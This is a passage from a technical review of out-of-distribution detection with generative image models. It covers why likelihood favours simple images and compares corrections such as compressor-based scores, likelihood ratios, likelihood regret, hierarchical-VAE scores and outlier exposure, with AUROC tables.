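A later result distinguishes between the two explanations. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) repeated the experiment with five flows trained on CIFAR-10, including a constant-volume Glow, the model for which Nalisnick and colleagues derived their formula. Noise averaged over 2 by 2 blocks has a pixel variance of about 0.021, less than half that of SVHN, so the formula predicts a high likelihood. The constant-volume Glow instead gave these images likelihoods so low that they were left off the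 plot.

These images also show that likelihood rises with the kinds of simplicity that the model can exploit. An image made of 2 by 2 blocks contains only 768 independent values, so 6,144 bits are enough to describe it exactly, while Glow needs about 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The blocky noise is therefore simpler if complexity means the length of the shortest possible description. But a model that has learned the smoothness of photographs is bad at predicting the sharp, random edges between the blocks.

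### File size as a measure of complexity

Serrà and colleagues based their measure of image complexity on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given image. No algorithm can compute it, but the size of a losslessly compressed file plus the fixed length of the decompression program is an upper bound. They compressed images with PNG, JPEG2000 and the more recent FLIF, which usually produced the smallest files. They divided the file size, excluding the header, by the number of pixel values to get a complexity L(x) in bits per dimension.

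Across all the datasets, the correlation between L and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. A correlation of −0.9 means that file size accounts for about 81% of the variance in log-likelihood. But the datasets include single-colour images and pure noise, and extreme cases like these strengthen a correlation.

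Serrà and colleagues pointed out that file size could almost replace the likelihood. This holds for SVHN, where treating large PNG files as OOD gives an AUROC of 0.077 and the likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives 0.083. Both scores usually rank SVHN images as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images.

For other datasets, file size and likelihood give opposite results. Traffic signs usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.356), yet Glow usually gives them lower likelihoods (0.609). The same is true of the faces in CelebA (0.414 for file size, 0.621 for likelihood). Glow has therefore learned something about CIFAR-10 besides how complex its images are, and a detector might be able to use it by cancelling the effect of complexity.

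### A likelihood ratio against a compressor

The score that Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracts the complexity from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

A high S marks an input as OOD. One can derive the score by treating the compressor as a second probability model. If the compressor turns image x into B(x) bits, this model assigns x the probability 2^(−B(x)). These probabilities add up to at most one over all images, because a decodable format has only a limited number of short codes.

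Let M be the trained model and M₀ the compressor. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x came from M₀:

P(M₀ | x) / P(M | x) = [p(x | M₀) · P(M₀)] / [p(x | M) · P(M)]

If both models are equally probable beforehand, the logarithm of the odds is

−B(x) − log₂ p(x | M) = D · S(x)

So S is a log-likelihood ratio divided by the number of dimensions. It is positive when the general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. Both need few bits for a plain image, so the effect of plainness on S should largely cancel.

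The following example uses the bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured with Glow. The compressor's figures are invented but plausible.

| Image | Glow | Compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| House number | 2.39 | 2.70 | −0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 4.40 | −0.94 |
| Random values | 15.77 | 8.00 | 7.77 |

The grey image and the house number both look more familiar than the photograph if judged by likelihood alone, but the photograph is the most familiar of the four when judged by S. Glow uses 0.94 fewer bits per dimension than the compressor on the photograph, but only 0.31 fewer on the house number.

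The ranking is now right, but a test based on the Bayesian reading would still accept the house number. Its S is below zero, and over 3,072 dimensions the odds in favour of Glow are about 2⁹⁵² to 1, because Glow predicts even unfamiliar photographs better than a general compressor does. Serrà and colleagues list S > 0 as one possible rule for rejecting an image, along with a threshold taken from the training images' scores. Their experiments use the AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold.

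### Where the correction works and where it fails

With FLIF as the compressor, S raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 for Glow and from 0.083 to 0.929 for PixelCNN++. On Constant, Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST, where the likelihood's AUROC had been close to 0, S reached 1.000 with both models. Glow's AUROC also rose from 0.609 to 0.931 on traffic signs and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

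These figures are slightly too favourable, because the in-distribution images came from CIFAR-10's training set. When Serrà and colleagues scored CIFAR-10's own test images as if they were OOD, S gave an AUROC of 0.618 with Glow instead of 0.5.

The performance of S depends heavily on the choice of compressor, although "Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models" describes S as free of parameters. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, JPEG2000 gave the highest AUROC, 0.974, compared with 0.950 for FLIF and 0.787 for PNG. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, JPEG2000 did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.493, while PNG reached 0.841 and FLIF 0.997.

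The compressor may also explain why larger models appear to do better. Serrà and colleagues report that the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.765 to 0.783 and then to 0.950 as they enlarged Glow, and they name PNG as the compressor for all three values. But their comparison of compressors, which uses the largest Glow, lists 0.950 for FLIF and 0.787 for PNG. If the 0.950 in the first series also comes from FLIF, then doubling the number of flow steps in each block from 16 to 32 raised the AUROC with PNG only from 0.783 to 0.787.

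Serrà and colleagues trained models only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Other researchers found serious failures when they used different training sets. Osada and colleagues used Glow with JPEG2000, and Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching with PNG.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood, flow matching | S, flow matching and PNG | S, Glow and JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.941 |
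| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.528 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.041 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | – |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | – |

The correction worsens a nearly perfect score for models trained on SVHN. For the model trained on CelebA, it inverts a moderately useful score on CIFAR-10 and makes the existing inversion on SVHN worse.

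A likely reason is that S depends on the compressor's performance on each kind of image as well as the model's. Suppose a model trained on faces needs 3.0 bits per dimension for a face and 3.6 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while PNG needs 5.0 and 6.0. The face correctly gets the higher likelihood. But S is lower for the photograph (−2.4) than for the face (−2.0), which makes the photograph look more familiar. Serrà and colleagues expected a universal compressor to do better than the trained model on complex OOD images. But a model trained on one kind of photograph can beat PNG by a wide margin on another.

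Correcting for complexity therefore doesn't work in general, but the bias also appears in newer models. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found it in diffusion models, mainly in the parts of the likelihood that involve little noise. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found it in a type of flow matching. They corrected a different score, used to tell whether an image was in the training set, by dividing it by JPEG file size.

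### The same order within a single test set

Comparisons between datasets don't show whether complexity matters or another difference does, such as how the images were cropped and resized. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking images within the CIFAR-10 test set by density. The images with the highest densities had smooth backgrounds and large even areas, while those with the lowest were cluttered and heavily textured.

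They compared several very different networks. Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (a transformer that predicts an image's pixels in sequence) were trained on CIFAR-10. The others had been pretrained on other images. These were a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn without labels to turn images into lists of features and don't generate images.

Feature networks have no likelihood, so Lu and colleagues based a substitute on the formula for flows. They assumed the features follow a Gaussian. The formula's volume term uses the determinant of the Jacobian, which exists only when a network has as many outputs as inputs. They replaced this term with the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, which are the factors by which the network stretches space in its main directions. The result may not integrate to one, but it can still rank images.

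Many of the rankings agreed closely. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++, even though the two had trained on different datasets, and 0.75 between iGPT and each of them. I-JEPA's correlations were 0.46 with the diffusion model and 0.49 with iGPT.

Ranking the images by JPEG file size, smallest first, gave nearly the same order as PixelCNN++ (correlation 0.90) and a similar order to the diffusion model (0.76), iGPT (0.73) and I-JEPA (0.58). A cruder measure, the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.73. These results also fit the noise test that Lu and colleagues ran on images of house numbers, since faint noise makes neighbouring pixels differ and is hard to compress.

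DINOv2 was an exception. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images was nearly uncorrelated with those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (−0.07 to −0.02). Lu and colleagues suspect this is because the 32-pixel images were enlarged to the much higher resolution that DINOv2 is designed for. On full-size ImageNet photographs of eagles, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model correlated with one another (0.54 to 0.57) and with JPEG size (0.51 to 0.66). This supports their explanation, although I-JEPA and the diffusion model were also given enlarged CIFAR-10 images and still ranked them from simple to complex.

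Lu and colleagues also combined Glow's likelihood with JPEG size, in a correction inspired by Serrà and colleagues, and report that the result still followed complexity, with a correlation of 0.96 with the JPEG ranking. They conclude that such corrections can improve detection without removing the bias. This result needs caution because they define JPEG complexity as the negative of the file size. Adding it to the log-likelihood, as the label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests, would strengthen the preference for simple images, whereas the score of Serrà and colleagues weakens it.

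### Retraining on the most complex images

The ranking may reflect the training data. If CIFAR-10 contains many plain images, a good density model should give plain images high density. Lu and colleagues tested this by removing the plain images and training new models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, about 5,000 of the busiest pictures. They then trained models on a single picture, the training image to which Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT had all given the lowest density.

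The table shows how closely each new model's ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images matched the ranking by the same type of model trained on the full set. The two values in a cell come from two points in training.

| Training images | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% | 0.80, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Single most complex image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.13 |
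| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

After training on only the busiest pictures, all three models still gave plain images the highest likelihood, although the training data contained none. If the ranking had followed the frequencies in the training data, busy test images would have come first. For iGPT and Glow, training on a single cluttered picture was enough to produce most of the usual order.

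After training on the single image, PixelCNN++ instead ranked test images mainly by how much they resembled that picture, so not every kind of training produces the simple-to-complex order. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted the picture's colours and textures.

The order is absent in iGPT and PixelCNN++ before training, so it must come from training. Untrained Glow already shows part of it, which suggests that Glow's architecture gives simple images higher likelihood and that training strengthens this effect.

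These results rule out the idea that models give plain images higher likelihood because plain images were common in training, but finer regularities that all photographs share could still have an influence. Even in a cluttered picture, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose a model is trained only on cluttered pictures in which the difference between neighbours follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and it learns this distribution exactly. A smoother image, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then scores higher for the same reason that narrow data score highly under a Gaussian fitted to wider data. It gains on average 0.48 natural-log units, or about 0.7 bits, for every pair of neighbours.

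One picture contains thousands of pairs of neighbouring pixels, so a mechanism like this could work even with a single training image. Lu and colleagues don't commit to any mechanism and describe the reason for the ranking as an open problem.

### A proposed mechanism in normalizing flows

Osada and colleagues had earlier proposed a cause specific to flows. They argue that a flow maps simple images to high-density regions of its latent space, which are near the centre if the latent distribution is Gaussian, and that it can also stretch the space around these images more. Both effects would raise the likelihood.

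Their argument rests on an inequality. Let z be the latent point of image x, let K be the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances near x, and let P be the probability that a latent point drawn from the neighbourhood of z falls within a distance ε of it. Then

(ε² / K²) · (1 − P) ≤ c · exp(C(x))

where C(x) is the JPEG2000 size in bits per dimension and c is a constant. The first step uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average. If the images generated from around z differ little from x, and the flow stretches their differences by at most K, then few of the latent points can be far from z. The second step connects these differences to complexity. Osada and colleagues generated images from small regions around the latent points of six pooled-noise images, and found that the average squared difference from the original grew roughly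 exponentially with C(x).

For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so either P must be close to 1 or K must be large. Osada and colleagues interpret a large P as a sign that z lies where the Gaussian is dense. This interpretation is weak because, in 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 contains practically none of a standard Gaussian's probability, even when the ball is at the Gaussian's centre. If P is a probability under that Gaussian, then 1 − P is practically 1 everywhere, and the inequality implies only that the flow must stretch space strongly around simple images, not that it moves them towards the centre.

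The experimental evidence is better. Osada and colleagues tested five flows on pooled noise and on altered versions of 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images. They made the test images simpler by averaging over blocks, or more complex by adding small patches of weak noise. In every flow and on both sets of images, simpler images lay closer to the centre of the latent space. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term also rose as the images became simpler. Lu and colleagues likewise found that Glow's two terms tend to rise together across the CIFAR-10 test images, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

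SVHN fits this account less well. In the Glow model of Osada and colleagues, its images lie about 55.4 (the square root of 3,072) from the centre, as do CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that SVHN's unfamiliarity moves its images away from the centre, its simplicity moves them closer, and the two effects happen to cancel. But they did not measure the outward effect separately, so the cancellation remains an assumption.

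Their detector treats complexity as a separate variable instead of subtracting it. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the pairs of file size and latent log-density from 1,024 training images, and flags a test image if its pair is improbable. Unlike S, it can flag an image for being either unusually simple or unusually complex for the training set. With a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.935 on SVHN, 0.999 on CelebA and 0.935 on TinyImageNet. File size separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 but not CelebA, while the latent density does the reverse.

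Osada and colleagues also report large gains for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, but they almost certainly counted high likelihood as evidence that an input is OOD when they scored the plain-likelihood baseline. They give it an AUROC of 0.834 on SVHN, where Serrà and colleagues found 0.083, and 1.000 on pooled noise of a single colour, which should receive the highest likelihoods. With the baseline corrected, adding file size raises the AUROC on SVHN from 0.166 to 0.953 but lowers it from 0.856 to 0.757 on CelebA and from 0.768 to 0.749 on TinyImageNet.

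## Digits scored by a model of clothing: background pixels and likelihood ratios

FashionMNIST and MNIST both contain small grayscale images on a black background, but a digit leaves more of the image black than a shirt does. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued that these black pixels explain why a model trained on clothing gives digits such high likelihoods.

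A PixelCNN++ model trained on FashionMNIST encoded FashionMNIST test images at 2.92 bits per dimension and MNIST images at 1.64, a difference of about 1,000 bits per image. Over ten training runs, the AUROC of plain likelihood averaged 0.089, which means that MNIST images usually received higher likelihood than FashionMNIST images.

### Which pixels raise the likelihood

PixelCNN++ gives every pixel its own probability, so the log-likelihood of an image is a sum with one term per pixel. Ren and colleagues plotted these terms as a map of the image and found that the black background dominated the total for both the clothing and the digit images. The share of pixels with the value zero had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals and the digit 1, which leave much of the picture black.

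Black areas also compress well, so this is one case of the effect of complexity. The pixel map adds that the excess likelihood comes from a particular part of the image, which a detector might be able to remove. Ren and colleagues treat each pixel as belonging either to the background or to the part that carries the meaning, here the object:

log p(x) = Σ over background pixels of log p(x_d | earlier pixels) + Σ over object pixels of log p(x_d | earlier pixels)

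A digit can have a low object sum and still have a higher total than a shirt. Separating the object from the background in real images is hard, so the method uses a second model that should predict the background well and the object poorly.

### A background model trained on noisy copies

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the in-distribution images as usual.
2. Make noisy copies of the same images. Each pixel value has a probability μ of being replaced by a random one.
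3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the noisy copies, optionally with a penalty of strength λ on large weights.
4. Score each test image, without noise, under both models and subtract:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p₀ is the density of the background model, and a low likelihood ratio marks an input as OOD. The right amount of noise should destroy the shapes of the garments but leave the large black areas recognisable. If both models predict the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the difference between the models on the object remains.

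For example, suppose each picture has 100 pixels. A shirt covers 50 of them in one picture, a digit covers 20 in another, and the rest are black. Both models use 0.2 bits for a black pixel and 5 bits for a pixel in a pen stroke, which neither has learned to predict. The clothing model uses 4 bits for a shirt pixel, while the background model uses 6 because it was trained on images in which noise obscured the shirts.

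| Image | Black pixels | Object pixels | Clothing model | Background model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 50 | 50 | 210 bits | 310 bits | 100 bits |
| Digit | 80 | 20 | 116 bits | 116 bits | 0 bits |

The clothing model gives the digit a likelihood 2⁹⁴ times as high as the shirt's, although it predicts pen strokes worse than shirts. The likelihood ratio, however, is higher for the shirt. Ren and colleagues observed the same pattern in their experiment, where the ratios clustered around zero for MNIST images and were mostly positive for FashionMNIST images.

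The cancellation can't be exact if the background model learns the noise correctly. With μ = 0.3, a pixel that was certain to be black stays black only about 70% of the time, which adds log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, to its negative log-likelihood under the background model. In the example, this raises the ratio to about 126 bits for the shirt and 41 for the digit. An entirely black picture would score 51 bits, so the ratio would rank it as closer to the training data than the digit.

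The ratio also adds up over object pixels, so a large garment can score higher than a small one because of its size. The images with the highest ratios were shirts and bags. Rare patterns, such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps, had the lowest ratios.

### Digits, bacteria and house numbers

The likelihood ratio raised the average AUROC on MNIST from 0.089 to 0.973 with noise alone, and to 0.994 with noise and the weight penalty. On SVHN, with PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. The standard error over ten runs was 0.032, compared with 0.003 for plain likelihood, which implies that single runs of the ratio typically differed from the average by about 0.1.

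Ren and colleagues developed the method for a problem in genetics. A classifier that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA will receive fragments from species that nobody has catalogued, and it should flag these instead of assigning them to a known group. Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict each letter of a 250-letter fragment from the letters before it. The training data came from ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Streptococcus*, and the OOD test data came from 60 groups discovered after 2016.

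Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, so the main problem was that likelihoods for known and unknown groups overlapped, not that they were inverted. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a fragment comes from one of the ten known groups. The likelihood ratio depended much less on GC-content and reached an AUROC of 0.755. The best other method tested was an adapted version of ODIN, a score based on a classifier's confidence, which reached 0.697. Groups that were genetically more distant from the training data were easier to detect.

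The genome result is more modest, but the test was realistic. The researchers tuned on another 60 groups, discovered between 2011 and 2016, as a laboratory could do with its own past discoveries.

A perfect classifier trained to tell clean images from an equal number of noisy copies would output exactly the logarithm of p(x)/p₀(x). In practice, a classifier trained this way did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.455 on MNIST and 0.508 on SVHN. Digits and house numbers are neither clean training images nor noisy copies of them, so the training data do not determine what the classifier should output for them. The ratio's success therefore depends on how the two density models happen to behave on unfamiliar images.

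### Tuning and attempts to reproduce the result

The method needs no OOD images for training, but it needs some to choose μ and λ. For the clothing model, Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of these values on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. In the run they show, six of the nine had an AUROC below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.798.

Ren and colleagues also tried tuning without real OOD images, using FashionMNIST images with 2% of the pixels changed instead. This led to μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which still gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST but only 0.414 on NotMNIST. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune, but a setting that works for digits can fail for letters.

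Three other groups tested the method on SVHN with models trained on CIFAR-10: Wang, Dai and colleagues in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020); Xiao, Yan and Amit in *Likelihood Regret* (2020); and Choi, Yoon and colleagues in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021).

| Experiment | Type of model | AUROC on SVHN |
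|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.931 |
| Wang and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues | VAE | 0.96 |
| Xiao, Yan and Amit | VAE | 0.265 |
| Choi, Yoon and colleagues | VAE | 0.050 |
| Choi, Yoon and colleagues | Glow | 0.479 |

The results for VAEs range from almost complete inversion to almost perfect detection. The VAE that reached 0.96 on SVHN scored only 0.08 on ImageNet photographs and 0.00 on random noise. Xiao, Yan and Amit suggest that the method is poorly suited to VAEs because a VAE compresses the image into a few hidden variables, which smooths out the pixel-by-pixel contrast that the ratio depends on.

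PixelCNN++ was also sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues found that, with the standard settings, the ratio rejected CIFAR-10's own test images as OOD (AUROC above 0.9). They had to change the settings to get a usable detector, which then had an AUROC of 0.04 on single-colour images. This suggests that plain backgrounds did not cancel in the ratio.

### A flow trained on images in general

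Serrà and colleagues used a compressor for the comparison instead of noisy copies. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared the trained model with one trained on a very broad collection of photographs. They argue that a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters, learns much the same local regularities from any set of natural images. These regularities dominate the likelihood.

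Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, ranked images by likelihood in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair. Models trained on SVHN and on CIFAR-10 therefore both tend to give higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers, which are smoother images. This accounts for the asymmetry between the two datasets, since likelihood ranks the training distribution higher only when the model was trained on the smoother dataset.

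A much simpler score than Glow's likelihood ranked images in a similar order. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours, estimated how common each difference is, and added up the logarithms of these estimates over the image. The score's rank correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83, and above 0.95 for Glow models trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

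They also separated local texture from recognisable content. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Combining the wave strengths of one image with the wave positions of another gives a picture that looks mostly like the second image. But its likelihood correlated strongly with that of the first image (above 0.8) and hardly at all with that of the second (below 0.05).

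Changing the architecture also changed the result. A Glow with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for local patterns, modelled FashionMNIST much worse than the convolutional version, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. But it was better at detecting MNIST as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.15.

Schirrmeister and colleagues propose scoring an image by its log-likelihood under the in-distribution model minus its log-likelihood under the general model. An image counts as familiar if specialised training made it more likely. The table shows results for Glow with three comparisons. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.

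| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood alone | Minus PNG | Minus general Glow | Minus general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Unlike the PNG correction, correcting with the general Glow does not worsen detection where likelihood alone already works. But the two models must have the same architecture. The general PixelCNN++ models CIFAR-10 photographs much better than Glow does, and its advantage on house numbers is smaller. Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore penalises the photographs more, and the house numbers still score higher.

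An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why matching matters. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and drew 80,000 images from it, which gave them a dataset whose true density they could estimate. They then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on these images. An energy-based model gives each image a score that is not normalised to a total probability of one. Their OOD inputs were images made by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, which have a higher true density than ordinary samples. The energy-based model gave the two sets much more similar scores than their true densities warranted. With so few images in so many dimensions, a model's built-in biases strongly affect its density away from the data. Two models with the same biases are more likely to make the same errors there, and those errors can cancel in a likelihood ratio.

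The general model also has to cover the right kind of image. In a test on MRI brain scans, Schirrmeister and colleagues treated one type of scan as in-distribution and three others as OOD. The AUROC was 0.533 for likelihood, 0.683 for the ratio with the model of web images and 0.783 for the ratio with a model of brain scans. The brain-scan model was trained on all four types, including the three OOD types, so the result doesn't show how well the ratio would detect a type absent from that training.

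Glow's likelihood can be corrected without a second model. Glow processes an image in three stages and sets aside part of the result after each, so its log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions. The first two make up most of the sum and agree closely across different Glow models. The last stage works on a 4 by 4 grid and captures the overall shape. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-stage values of a CIFAR-10 photograph with the earlier values of a house number, the object in the resulting picture came from the photograph. Using only the last stage's contribution as the score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929.

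### Refitting the encoder to one image

Likelihood regret, the method of Xiao, Yan and Amit, compares a VAE with a version of itself adjusted to the test image. The method keeps the decoder fixed and continues to train the encoder on the single test image, raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) as far as it can. The regret is the improvement:

regret(x) = ELBO with the refitted encoder − ELBO with the original encoder

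A high regret marks an input as OOD. The encoder has already been fitted to the training data, so refitting it should help little on similar images and more on unfamiliar ones.

The formula for the ELBO shows what this measures. The ELBO equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence between the encoder's estimate and the correct distribution of the hidden variables for that image. Refitting the encoder leaves log p(x) unchanged, so it cancels exactly:

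regret(x) = KL divergence of the original estimate − KL divergence of the refitted estimate

The regret therefore measures only how much the encoder's estimate can improve and contains no likelihood. Xiao, Yan and Amit computed both terms in their experiments with a tighter bound that averages over several samples. With unlimited samples, both terms would equal log p(x) and the regret would be zero, so the method relies on the approximation being imperfect.

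The method raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.193 to 0.875 for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST from 0.201 to 0.988 for one trained on FashionMNIST. The decoder has to stay fixed. When the researchers refitted it as well, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, because the whole network can adapt to almost any single image. The method was weaker on photographs with textures like those of CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN. It also did somewhat worse than likelihood where likelihood already worked. For a VAE trained on SVHN, *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.924 for the regret and 0.982 for likelihood.

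Refitting takes up to 0.3 seconds per image. Choi, Yoon and colleagues avoid it with a score called ROSE, which estimates how far the model's parameters would move if the test image joined the training set. It needs only the gradient g of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters:

score = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how large such gradients usually are for training images. The researchers compute this score for each layer, rescale the scores, and take the largest. In their tests, ROSE processed about 110 images per second, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret. ROSE had an AUROC of 0.907 on SVHN, below the 0.953 they measured for likelihood regret, and both methods were close to chance on LSUN.

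### The upper layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables. The lowest layers describe fine detail, and the highest describe the general content of the image. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) use this structure to remove the influence of detail.

They illustrate the layers with a model of celebrity faces that reconstructs a man in sunglasses. When the model discards the lowest hidden variables and fills them in with typical values, the sunglasses turn into ordinary glasses. When it discards more layers, the glasses disappear. Reconstructions from the upper layers thus more closely resemble what is common in the training data. Likewise, when a model of clothing reconstructs a digit from its upper layers, the result looks more like a garment.

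The score is the ELBO minus L>k, another lower bound on the log-likelihood. The ELBO uses the encoder's estimates for all layers. L>k uses them only above layer k and samples the lowest k layers from the model's prior given the layers above. The subtraction cancels log p(x), as in likelihood regret. A high score marks an input as OOD.

The clothing model needed an average of 0.420 bits per dimension for FashionMNIST images with all its layers and 0.476 without the lowest, a difference of 0.056. For MNIST digits it needed 0.317 and 0.601, a difference of 0.284. The digits therefore need fewer bits than the clothing when the model uses every layer, but the number rises far more when it can't use the lowest one. Scoring images by this difference instead of the ELBO raised the AUROC from 0.268 to 0.984. With the best model trained on CIFAR-10, which had ten layers, the difference gave an AUROC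 of 0.891 on SVHN.

These results depend on the choice of k. Havtorn and colleagues report the k with the highest AUROC for each OOD dataset, which a detector facing unknown inputs couldn't choose in this way. The averages for the ten-layer model show how much this matters:

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-10, added bits per dimension | SVHN, added bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1 | 5.28 | 4.27 |
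| Lowest 2 | 16.24 | 22.75 |

With k = 1, house numbers lose less on average than photographs, so they look more familiar. With k = 2, the order is correct. For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an image if any value is unusual for the training distribution, but they report no test of this rule.

### Training with known outliers

The methods above correct the score after training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changes the training itself. The model also sees a set of OOD images, and it minimises

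ordinary loss on in-distribution images + λ · outlier loss on OOD images

For a density model, the outlier loss can be a margin loss, which penalises the model unless in-distribution images score higher than outliers by a set amount. The training and test outliers come from different datasets, so the method works only if what the model learns from the training outliers also helps it detect the test ones. The method also requires collecting outliers, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists scraping, curating and downloading as the options.

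Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, and Schirrmeister and colleagues quote its AUROC on SVHN as 0.758. The corresponding classifier, which also used the CIFAR-10 labels, reached 0.984. Havtorn and colleagues list 0.984 for outlier exposure in a table of mostly generative methods, without noting that it comes from a classifier. The same table gives 0.628 for WAIC with PixelCNN on SVHN, but Ren and colleagues reported that value for genomes and 0.146 for SVHN.

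Schirrmeister and colleagues designed a different outlier loss, which falls as the in-distribution model gives a web image a lower likelihood than the general model does:

loss = −λ log σ((log p_general(x) − log p_in(x)) / T)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T controls how sharply the loss responds. With this loss, Glow's likelihood alone reached 0.955 on SVHN, and the ratio reached 0.986. With a margin loss, the likelihood reached 0.842 and the ratio 0.965.

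This kind of training does not rely on a model of ordinary images alone to recognise unfamiliar ones. The resulting likelihood is partly the output of a classifier that separates CIFAR-10 from web images. The table compares what each method needs and gives the AUROC on SVHN that its developers report for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Additional needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy background model | A second model, and outliers for tuning the noise | 0.931 |
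| General-image model | A large image collection and a matching architecture | 0.939 |
| Last stage of Glow | A flow with several stages | 0.929 |
| Likelihood regret | A VAE and refitting for every test image | 0.875 |
| Hierarchical VAE | A choice of k | 0.891 |
| Outlier loss with ratio | A general-image model and outliers in training | 0.986 |

### Darkened house numbers

Darkening a picture of a house number doesn't make it more like a photograph of a dog, so a reliable detector should flag it at any brightness. Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested this with VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled the brightness of SVHN images by factors from 0.2 to 1.8 and scored them with several versions of the ratio by Ren and colleagues, each using a background model trained on a different kind of corrupted image.

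| Background model trained on | 0.2 × brightness | Original | 1.8 × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.457 |
| Blur by singular values | 0.296 | 0.913 | 0.749 |
| Blur by frequencies | 0.653 | 0.938 | 0.886 |
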